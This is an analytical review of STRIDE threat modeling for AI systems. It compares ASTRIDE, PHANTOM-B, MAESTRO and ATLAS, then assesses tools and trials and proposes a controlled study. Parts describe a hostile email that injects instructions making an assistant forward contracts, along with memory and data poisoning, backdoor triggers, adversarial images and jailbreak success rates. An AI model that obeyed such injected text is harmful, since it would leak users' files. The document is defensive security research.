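| Threat under "A" | Likely STRIDE category | Mitigation in ASTRIDE's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Depends on the effect, often elevation of privilege or information disclosure | Filter the input |
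| Context poisoning | Tampering with the agent's memory | Check the memory with hashes |
| Unsafe tool invocation | Elevation of privilege, if the attacker couldn't use the tool directly | Control access to the tool |
| Reasoning subversion | Perhaps tampering | Constrain the reasoning and record justifications |

The mitigations also belong to the existing STRIDE categories, since hashes address tampering and access control addresses elevation of privilege. A team that records a threat only as "A" still has to work out which mitigation it needs.

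"A" would be a real kind of violation if it had its own property, but Bandara and colleagues don't propose one. One possible property is that an agent follows instructions only from people entitled to give them. Prompt injection violates this whatever the agent does next. But this property looks like a form of integrity, and Zhang and colleagues classify putting untrusted text in a prompt as tampering. It also wouldn't cover an agent that misuses a tool by mistake.

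"A" is therefore a weak category but a reasonable prompt. A team sorting threats may record the same hostile email under both "A" and elevation of privilege, but the category is an easy way to remind a team still searching for threats to examine the agent.

### PHANTOM-B beside STRIDE

Shostack's PHANTOM-B, released in July 2026, is a second list with its own name and scope. It has eight prompts, which a team applies to each language model in its diagram:

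| Prompt | What the team asks |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone get instructions into the model's input? |
| Hallucination | What happens if the model's answers are false? |
| Anthropomorphization | Does the design treat the model as a thinking being with a conscience? |
| Non-explainability | Who will need an explanation of an output? |
| Training issues | What if the training data is poor, or someone poisoned it? |
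| Over-reliance | What does the model decide or control without a check? |
| Missing security engineering | Has the team done the ordinary security work, including limits on the model's access to data? |
| Biases | Which biases does the model have, and are they acceptable here? |

In Shostack's example, a company downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own server. PHANTOM-B covers the front end and the program that runs the model, while STRIDE covers the whole system, including the download, where someone could tamper with the weights.

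Shostack designed PHANTOM-B for people who call a model, so it excludes threats to those who train one. Its "Training issues" entry can help a caller choose a model, but no entry covers someone copying the model or working out whose records are in its training set. The list also has no controls. Shostack says other sources cover them well and that they change faster than the threats do.

In January 2020, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack was still considering whether to treat attacks on machine learning as subsets of STRIDE. By 2026 he had concluded that STRIDE "may not always respond to the unique threats from LLMs". His 2020 post, though, was about machine learning in general, while PHANTOM-B covers only language models. Several of PHANTOM-B's prompts would make poor subsets of STRIDE, because hallucination and bias can occur without an attacker.

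His company gives mostly practical reasons for the new list. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes clients who found that existing catalogs of AI threats took a lot of effort to learn, and who worked through them only to rediscover things STRIDE already covers. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, says PHANTOM-B also came out of writing the second edition of Shostack's textbook, which has two new chapters on AI.

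### MAESTRO's seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a much larger alternative called MAESTRO. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) calls STRIDE a good starting point but says it falls short for agents in three ways. It doesn't address attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning. It struggles to model agents that act unpredictably on their own. It also doesn't explicitly consider interactions among many agents, such as collusion to manipulate prices.

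MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team assigns its components to the layers, goes through a list of threats for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In one example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants bad data in an agent's data store, which poisons the next version of the model. The team then assesses the risks, plans and implements mitigations, and monitors the system.

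Huang's first objection to STRIDE is only partly right. STRIDE doesn't name data poisoning, but a team that asks about tampering with its training set has a fair chance of identifying that threat. The objections about autonomy and collusion are stronger, since agents can do harm together without violating any permissions.

Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* gives another reason. An agent can act as a process, a data store, a data flow and an external entity, and one part of a system may trust it while another should treat it as hostile. This makes the diagram harder to draw, but it doesn't clearly break STRIDE, because the standard table already assigns all six threats to a process. A team can also draw the agent's memory as a separate data store and put a trust boundary around the agent.

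MAESTRO lists 50 threats by layer and five more that cross layers. Four layers have their own entry for denial of service. None of the 50 is named "prompt injection", which Huang mentions only later, under one type of conversational agent. A team could still find prompt injection through entries such as tool misuse or goal manipulation.

The framework's length may also limit its use. A year after its release, Leath and Huang (2026) wrote in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies had agents in production but no threat models for them.

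### What ATLAS adds

MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. It covers attackers' aims and techniques, mitigations and case studies. STRIDE can prompt a team to ask whether someone could tamper with a training set, and the team can then look up in ATLAS how attackers have done it. ATLAS also records how strong the evidence is for each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025).

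The ATLAS catalog is growing fast. It had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and EC-Council, a training organization, has more recently counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalog monthly and has expanded its coverage of agents. This makes ATLAS a good source of current examples, but it is unreasonable to expect a product team to memorize it.

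Researchers often use STRIDE to decide which parts of a system to examine, and a threat catalog to decide which attacks to look for there. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant, with attacks from ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models assigned to eight boundaries in the system. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) uses STRIDE on a robot that a language model controls, and finds that no single catalog adequately covers the robot's ordinary software, perception and planning.

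STRIDE can also reveal gaps in the catalogs and tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted 507 kinds of attack from 932 papers into a table based partly on STRIDE. None of the six public benchmarks it examined tested any of the 27 attacks that disrupt a service.

### One hostile email

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail, search their files and send replies. A stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to find recent contracts and forward them. This is indirect prompt injection, which the EchoLeak vulnerability allowed on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

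Using STRIDE, the team draws the sender, the mailbox, the assistant, the files and the flows between them. It asks whether the sender could pose as a colleague (spoofing) and whether someone could alter the message on its way (tampering). The hostile email passes both checks because it comes from its real sender and nobody has changed it. The useful question is whether the sender could gain the assistant's access to the files. An analyst who knows that an email can act as a command will say yes, record elevation of privilege and information disclosure, and limit what the assistant can search and send. Another analyst may see that the sender has no account and record neither threat.

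ASTRIDE keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds an "A" category that names prompt injection, so even a beginner should find the attack. The new category also covers the related threats that the assistant might save the injected instruction in its memory and follow it again later, or use its email tool without asking the user. The team then needs the original six categories to work out the consequences and choose controls.

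In PHANTOM-B, the "prompt injection" entry leads the team directly to the email. Under "over-reliance", the team can ask why the assistant can send contracts without approval. "Anthropomorphization" is a reminder not to depend on telling the assistant to ignore strangers, as if it were a sensible employee. Under "training issues", the team might realize that an email could contain the trigger for a backdoor in the model. Other entries reveal problems with no attacker, such as a summary that invents a deadline. But PHANTOM-B doesn't cover how to protect the files, so the team needs STRIDE or another source for that.

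### Choosing between the four answers

| Answer | Coverage | Overlap | Ease of learning | Does the label point to a control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the six | Depends on the analysts' examples | Some attacks fit several categories | Easy at first, but needs regular training | Usually, if it describes the effect |
| Redefine them | Narrow, unless the team also uses the old meanings | Each word has two meanings | Easy to memorize and to confuse | Sometimes |
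| Add "A" | Adds attacks on agents, but not bias or hallucination | Most "A" threats also fit another category | One more letter | Rarely |
| Add PHANTOM-B | Adds failures without an attacker, but not threats to trainers | Some prompts overlap | Eight more prompts | No, by design |

Keeping STRIDE's six categories works well for experts, but even they disagree about which category a threat belongs in. Sophos puts prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, Zhang and colleagues put it under tampering, and *STRIDE-AI* puts it under elevation of privilege. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by classifying each flaw by where the missing check belongs. If untrusted text ends up in a log, for example, they file the flaw under logging, because a programmer has to fix the logging code. Other teams could copy this rule whichever list they use.

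The two options also add very different amounts of work. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external parties, so the standard STRIDE table gives about 166 questions. Asking about "A" for each of the four language-model processes they examined adds four questions, while PHANTOM-B adds 32. Shostack says in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can apply it to any deployment in under an hour. For this system, that would leave less than two minutes per PHANTOM-B question, which is enough for a first pass but not much more.

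Those 32 questions seem worth asking because they cover failures that "A" leaves out and don't change the meaning of STRIDE. Shostack says he developed the list with large cloud companies and banks, but he gives no figures for what they found with it. A second list can also leave large gaps. In the trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, all three methods missed five of the nine OWASP risks that applied to the system, including risks from suppliers and from giving a model too much freedom to act.

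PHANTOM-B is also the wrong second list for some teams. A company that trains its own classifier would find nothing in it to raise the question of evasion, model extraction or membership inference. ATLAS would suit that company better, perhaps cut down to the few techniques an attacker could use against its model.

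## What do tools, templates and trials show about how well it works?

Tools can remind a team of attacks on machine learning if someone has already written those attacks into a template. There is much less evidence that extended versions of STRIDE help people find more threats than ordinary STRIDE. Most trials so far have tested a defence or collected opinions about a method.

### How a template turns a diagram into threats

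A user of the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool draws a data flow diagram and gets a list of possible threats to the system. The list depends on the template, which contains component types, properties and rules. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* calls the component types stencils. A user might drag a "web server" stencil onto the diagram, then fill in its properties, such as whether it sanitizes its input.

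Each rule has an Include condition and an Exclude condition. The tool lists the threat if the Include condition is true, unless the Exclude condition is true as well. Microsoft gives the example of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers:

- **Include:** the target is a web server or a web application.
- **Exclude:** the target sanitizes both its input and its output.

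If the server sanitizes only its input, the tool still lists the threat.

A rule for poisoning could work in the same way:

- **Include:** data flows into a training store from outside the company.
- **Exclude:** the store accepts only files that match the supplier's checksums.
- **Threat:** an outsider could add or change training examples so that the finished model misbehaves.

The Exclude condition would hide a real threat, because data that was bad from the start can still match the supplier's checksums. It would be safer to leave the condition empty and let the team decide whether its checks are good enough.

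The rule also works only if the user draws the right diagram. Someone who uses the general "data store" stencil for a training set won't trigger it, and neither will someone who leaves out the training set because a vendor trained the model. *Threat Modeling Knowledge Bases and Templates* (tmart234, 2022) warns against relying too much on a template for this reason. A threat missing from the list is much harder to notice than a false alarm, which the user can dismiss.

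### Which templates cover machine learning?

Microsoft's official templates don't appear to include the questions from the guide by Marshall and colleagues, so a team that wants them in the tool has to write the rules itself. As of November 2022, the repository that Microsoft (2017) set up for the templates had a default template, one for Azure cloud services and one for medical devices. None of the three had changed since October 2019, a month before Microsoft published the guide.

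Gallucci's *threat model templates* (2026) fills some of the gap with a community template for Microsoft's tool, though it mostly covers cloud services such as Slack and Salesforce. The template adds "Abuse" to the six STRIDE categories and has at least two entries for abuse of AI. The "A" in ASTRIDE does not stand for "Abuse".

Commercial tools offer more. IriusRisk's *AI Threat Modeling & Machine Learning* describes a library of 28 components for AI systems, also available in the company's free edition. SecureFlag's *ThreatCanvas Adds Risk Templates for OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2026) announces templates for OWASP's lists of risks to language models and agents. SecureFlag's tool can also attach threats to developers' work-tracking tickets.

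The number of components in a library is a poor measure of the quality of its rules. For example, a library could have a detailed symbol for a training set but no rule about who may write to it.

### Husky AI

Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes how an analyst used Microsoft's tool in 2020 on Husky AI, a small machine learning system that judges whether a picture shows a husky. The tool generated 96 threats, many of them repetitive. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than three hours. The analyst still found the list useful because it included issues that people might not think of, but noted that engineers commonly complain about the noise.

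The analyst also brainstormed with STRIDE, trying to find at least one threat in each category for every asset. This work led to nine machine learning threats that seemed worth testing:

- Three involve finding or making pictures that the model misreads.
- Three concern the model file: reading it, changing it, and denying the change.
- The others are tampering with stored training images, poisoning third-party software libraries, and putting a backdoor in the notebook, a file of code for building the model.

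The post doesn't say how many of these nine were already among the tool's 96. The tool could easily have listed tampering with a stored file, but probably not misread pictures, since identifying that threat requires knowing that one of the processes is a classifier. The analyst had to supply that knowledge and recognize that changing a training image could change how the model behaves later.

Even then, the analyst labelled the perturbation attack as spoofing in the main text but as tampering in the appendix. The appendix suggests limiting the rate of queries, which is a standard defence against denial of service, so neither label led to it.

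Tufts University's *TMNT Overview* proposes showing users only the threats relevant to the part of the system they are working on. This could make a list of 96 threats easier to use, but it wouldn't add anything missing from the template.

### ThreatFinderAI's users

ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues, is meant to provide the knowledge that the Husky AI analyst had to supply. It looks up threats to each AI asset on the user's diagram, and the user decides which are relevant.

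To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. They worked without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat. These four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

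This result is encouraging, but it's hard to tell how much of the work the participants did themselves. The tool's catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have found all 44, but only 46% of their list would have matched the experts'. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many each participant kept.

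They also conclude that "participants effectively identified all potential threats", although three of the seven missed at least one. No group used ordinary STRIDE for comparison. Participants rated the tool's usability from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

In a second trial, a cloud architect used ThreatFinderAI to study a plan for a law firm in which a language model would draft objection letters and an advisor would check each one. The firm cared most about keeping customer data confidential. ThreatFinderAI suggested six threats to that data, which the architect narrowed to three: leaks through the prompt, leaks through the model's answer, and theft from the existing customer database.

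The architect set aside the case files, which came from an outside service, because they weren't directly critical to the firm. This may have been a mistake, since an instruction hidden in a case file could make the model leak customer data if the model had a way to send it out. A team that starts with the most valuable asset can overlook a less valuable one that an attacker could use to reach it.

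The tool's estimates of financial loss also need checking, because one result was far too high for its inputs. Those inputs were 90%-confidence estimates that the firm would lose customers at most five times in ten years, at a cost of no more than 500,000 Swiss francs each time. Five losses of that size would cost 2.5 million francs. Yet the tool's "pessimistic" result, which should have only a one-in-five chance of being too low, was about 2.67 million.

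### The pedestrian detector

*SecMLOps* combines a STRIDE analysis with attacks on a working model that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. The team rated 16 parts of the system for all six STRIDE threats, producing 96 ratings instead of the 58 that the standard table would have given.

Two of the team's six "high" ratings were for combinations that the standard table omits, namely tampering with the outside source of images and spoofing the flow that carries them. Omitting them might not have mattered much, since the team also rated spoofing the source and tampering with the flow "high", and all four can describe the same bad images.

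The ratings don't always match the text. According to the text, the process that runs the finished model faces a high risk from adversarial images. In the table, its only high rating is for denial of service, while tampering is medium and spoofing is low. Someone who read only the table could easily miss the danger of evasion.

The researchers then attacked the detector using 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from German cities. To poison the training data, they gave each pedestrian label a 10% chance of moving to another object, such as a tree. They also altered images at inference with two methods, a single-step change and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that works. These are the miss rates, averaged over several levels of false alarms, for pedestrians who were reasonably easy to see:

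| Attack | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Single-step change | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Single-step change and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences included adversarial training and a method that mixes patches from different training images. They worked well against these attacks but made the detector slightly worse on clean images. They also increased the average processing time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds, which could matter in a moving car.

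These results show that the defences help, but not that STRIDE helped anyone find the threats. The team decided to prioritize adversarial training after its data scientist demonstrated an attack, which may have persuaded them more than the STRIDE categories did.

### One chatbot and two defences

The 2026 framework *STRIDE-AI*, whose table gives one AI attack for each STRIDE category, has a similar problem. To validate it, its developers tested a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small language model from Meta. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails.

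The testers wrote or collected 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five types, and ran each prompt three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers and settled disagreements by discussion.

The testers then added two defences. They removed markup from retrieved documents, and they put each email between markers that identified it as a customer's text. They ran the attacks again and reported these success rates:

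| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (dividing an instruction into fragments) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these rates can't be exact. Each type of attack had 30 runs, so an 85% rate would mean 25.5 successes, and the overall 15% rate would mean 22.5 successes in 150 runs. Scoring each prompt once instead of three times doesn't explain these fractions, because with ten prompts per type of attack, every rate would be a multiple of 10%. The testers may have rounded to the nearest 5%, but they don't say so.

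It's also unclear why direct jailbreaks became so much less successful. Both defences apply to emails and other retrieved documents, but a direct jailbreak normally comes from the user. The testers may have put all the attacks into emails, or changed the system prompt in other ways.

*STRIDE-AI* says its threat model "correctly predicted" indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. But the closest entry in the table is "alignment bypass", and its example is a jailbreak that a user types. The testers had already identified the emails as a risk when they mapped the ways text could reach the model, so that step probably contributed more to the prediction than the table did.

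The two defences would have reduced the attack rate by the same amount if the testers had chosen them without a threat model, so the trial doesn't measure whether the categories help people find threats. To test the table, the researchers would have needed to give it to some analysts and not to others, then compare the threats each group found.

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) validated a different threat model partly in the same way. A safeguard on Mistral Small 3.1, another language model, reduced the rate of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 78% to 70%. This improvement is much smaller than the one *STRIDE-AI* reported, but that doesn't make Karagjaur's threat model worse. Karagjaur also gave the threat model a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1, which measures how well its list of assets matched the parts of the Mistral system,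 not how many of the system's threats it found.

### Controlled studies of ordinary STRIDE

Researchers have studied ordinary STRIDE more directly. In 2015, Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen published a study of students using it. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), they measured three things:

- **Productivity:** how many correct threats the analysts found per hour.
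- **Precision:** the share of the threats they reported that were correct.
- **Recall:** the share of all the real threats that they found.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarize the study as concluding that STRIDE is relatively time-consuming and prone to missed threats. Adding categories could reduce missed threats but make the analysis take even longer. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) warns that teams new to threat modeling may find the information about STRIDE overwhelming and overlook important things. A longer list of categories could make this worse.

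Changing how analysts go through the diagram may not help much. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites a comparison that found no significant difference in productivity or precision between STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction, which considers how connected elements exchange data.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version that aims to produce a shorter list of threats. One industrial team used each method:

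| Result | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats recorded | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats with enough detail | 12 | 13 |
| Threats with too little detail | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The STRIDE team recorded twice as many threats as the other team, but not more useful ones. The researchers gave both teams perfect precision because neither recorded an incorrect threat. If they had counted vague threats as failures, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 44%. A study of AI threats would need to count them that way, or "someone could attack the model" might count as a finding.

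### The closest comparison on an AI system

These experiments weren't about machine learning. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched for methods that cover machine learning and narrowed 337 papers to eight. Six had a case study, one had a proof of concept and one had a usability study. Two of the case studies were by Mauri and Damiani. The search took place in June 2025, so it didn't include ASTRIDE.

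When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods on the email system, ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four of the nine relevant OWASP risks, while the STRIDE-based method covered three. These figures count kinds of risk, so a method got the same credit for a risk whether it identified one serious attack or several. The researchers applied the methods themselves. They didn't test ordinary STRIDE, so the comparison can't show whether any of the three works better than it.

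Seven members of the company's development team also rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on all seven questions, including how well it identified AI threats and how much effort regular use would take, although it covered no more of the OWASP risks than ADMIn. But the developers had only read a report on the methods, so their ratings don't show how well the methods work in use. They also asked for templates, short training sessions and links to their ticketing system, which suggests that a slightly less thorough method might get more use if it fitted their routine.

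### A study that could settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign teams of developers and security engineers to different methods. Every team would get the same diagram, written description and time limit. The systems should include a classifier that a company trains itself, a chatbot that reads documents, and an agent that can act through tools. Five groups would be enough to separate the main explanations:

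| Group | What the teams receive |
|---|---|
| No method | Only the diagram and description |
| Ordinary STRIDE | The six categories with conventional examples |
| STRIDE with new examples | The same categories, plus examples of attacks on machine learning |
| STRIDE with a second list | The categories and a list such as PHANTOM-B |
| Attack examples only | The machine learning examples without STRIDE |

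The group with only attack examples is essential. If it did as well as the group that had both STRIDE and the examples, the improvement would have come from knowing about the attacks, not from the STRIDE categories. All the groups would also need equal training time, because an extra hour of teaching could improve results regardless of what it covered.

The answer key would be difficult to make. Taking it from OWASP's list would favour any method that used the same list. The researchers could instead combine the findings of independent experts with successful attacks by professional testers. They should also include flaws found after the experiment, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did when they tested automatic checks on later flaws in OpenClaw. Judges who don't know which method each team used would then decide which of the threats the team listed were real and specific enough to act on.

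The study would have to be much larger than the existing trials. Suppose teams find half of the threats on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers would need about 37 teams per group, or 185 for all five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 20-point difference would take only about 10 teams per group. A company could help with a smaller study, but that study would probably detect only large differences.

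The researchers should report recall, precision and time separately for conventional threats and machine learning threats, because a new list might help teams find prompt injection but leave them less time for stolen passwords. They should also have each team choose defences, then attack a copy of the system with those defences in place. If one team called an evasion attack spoofing and another called it tampering, this test would show whether the labels led to different defences and whether either defence worked.
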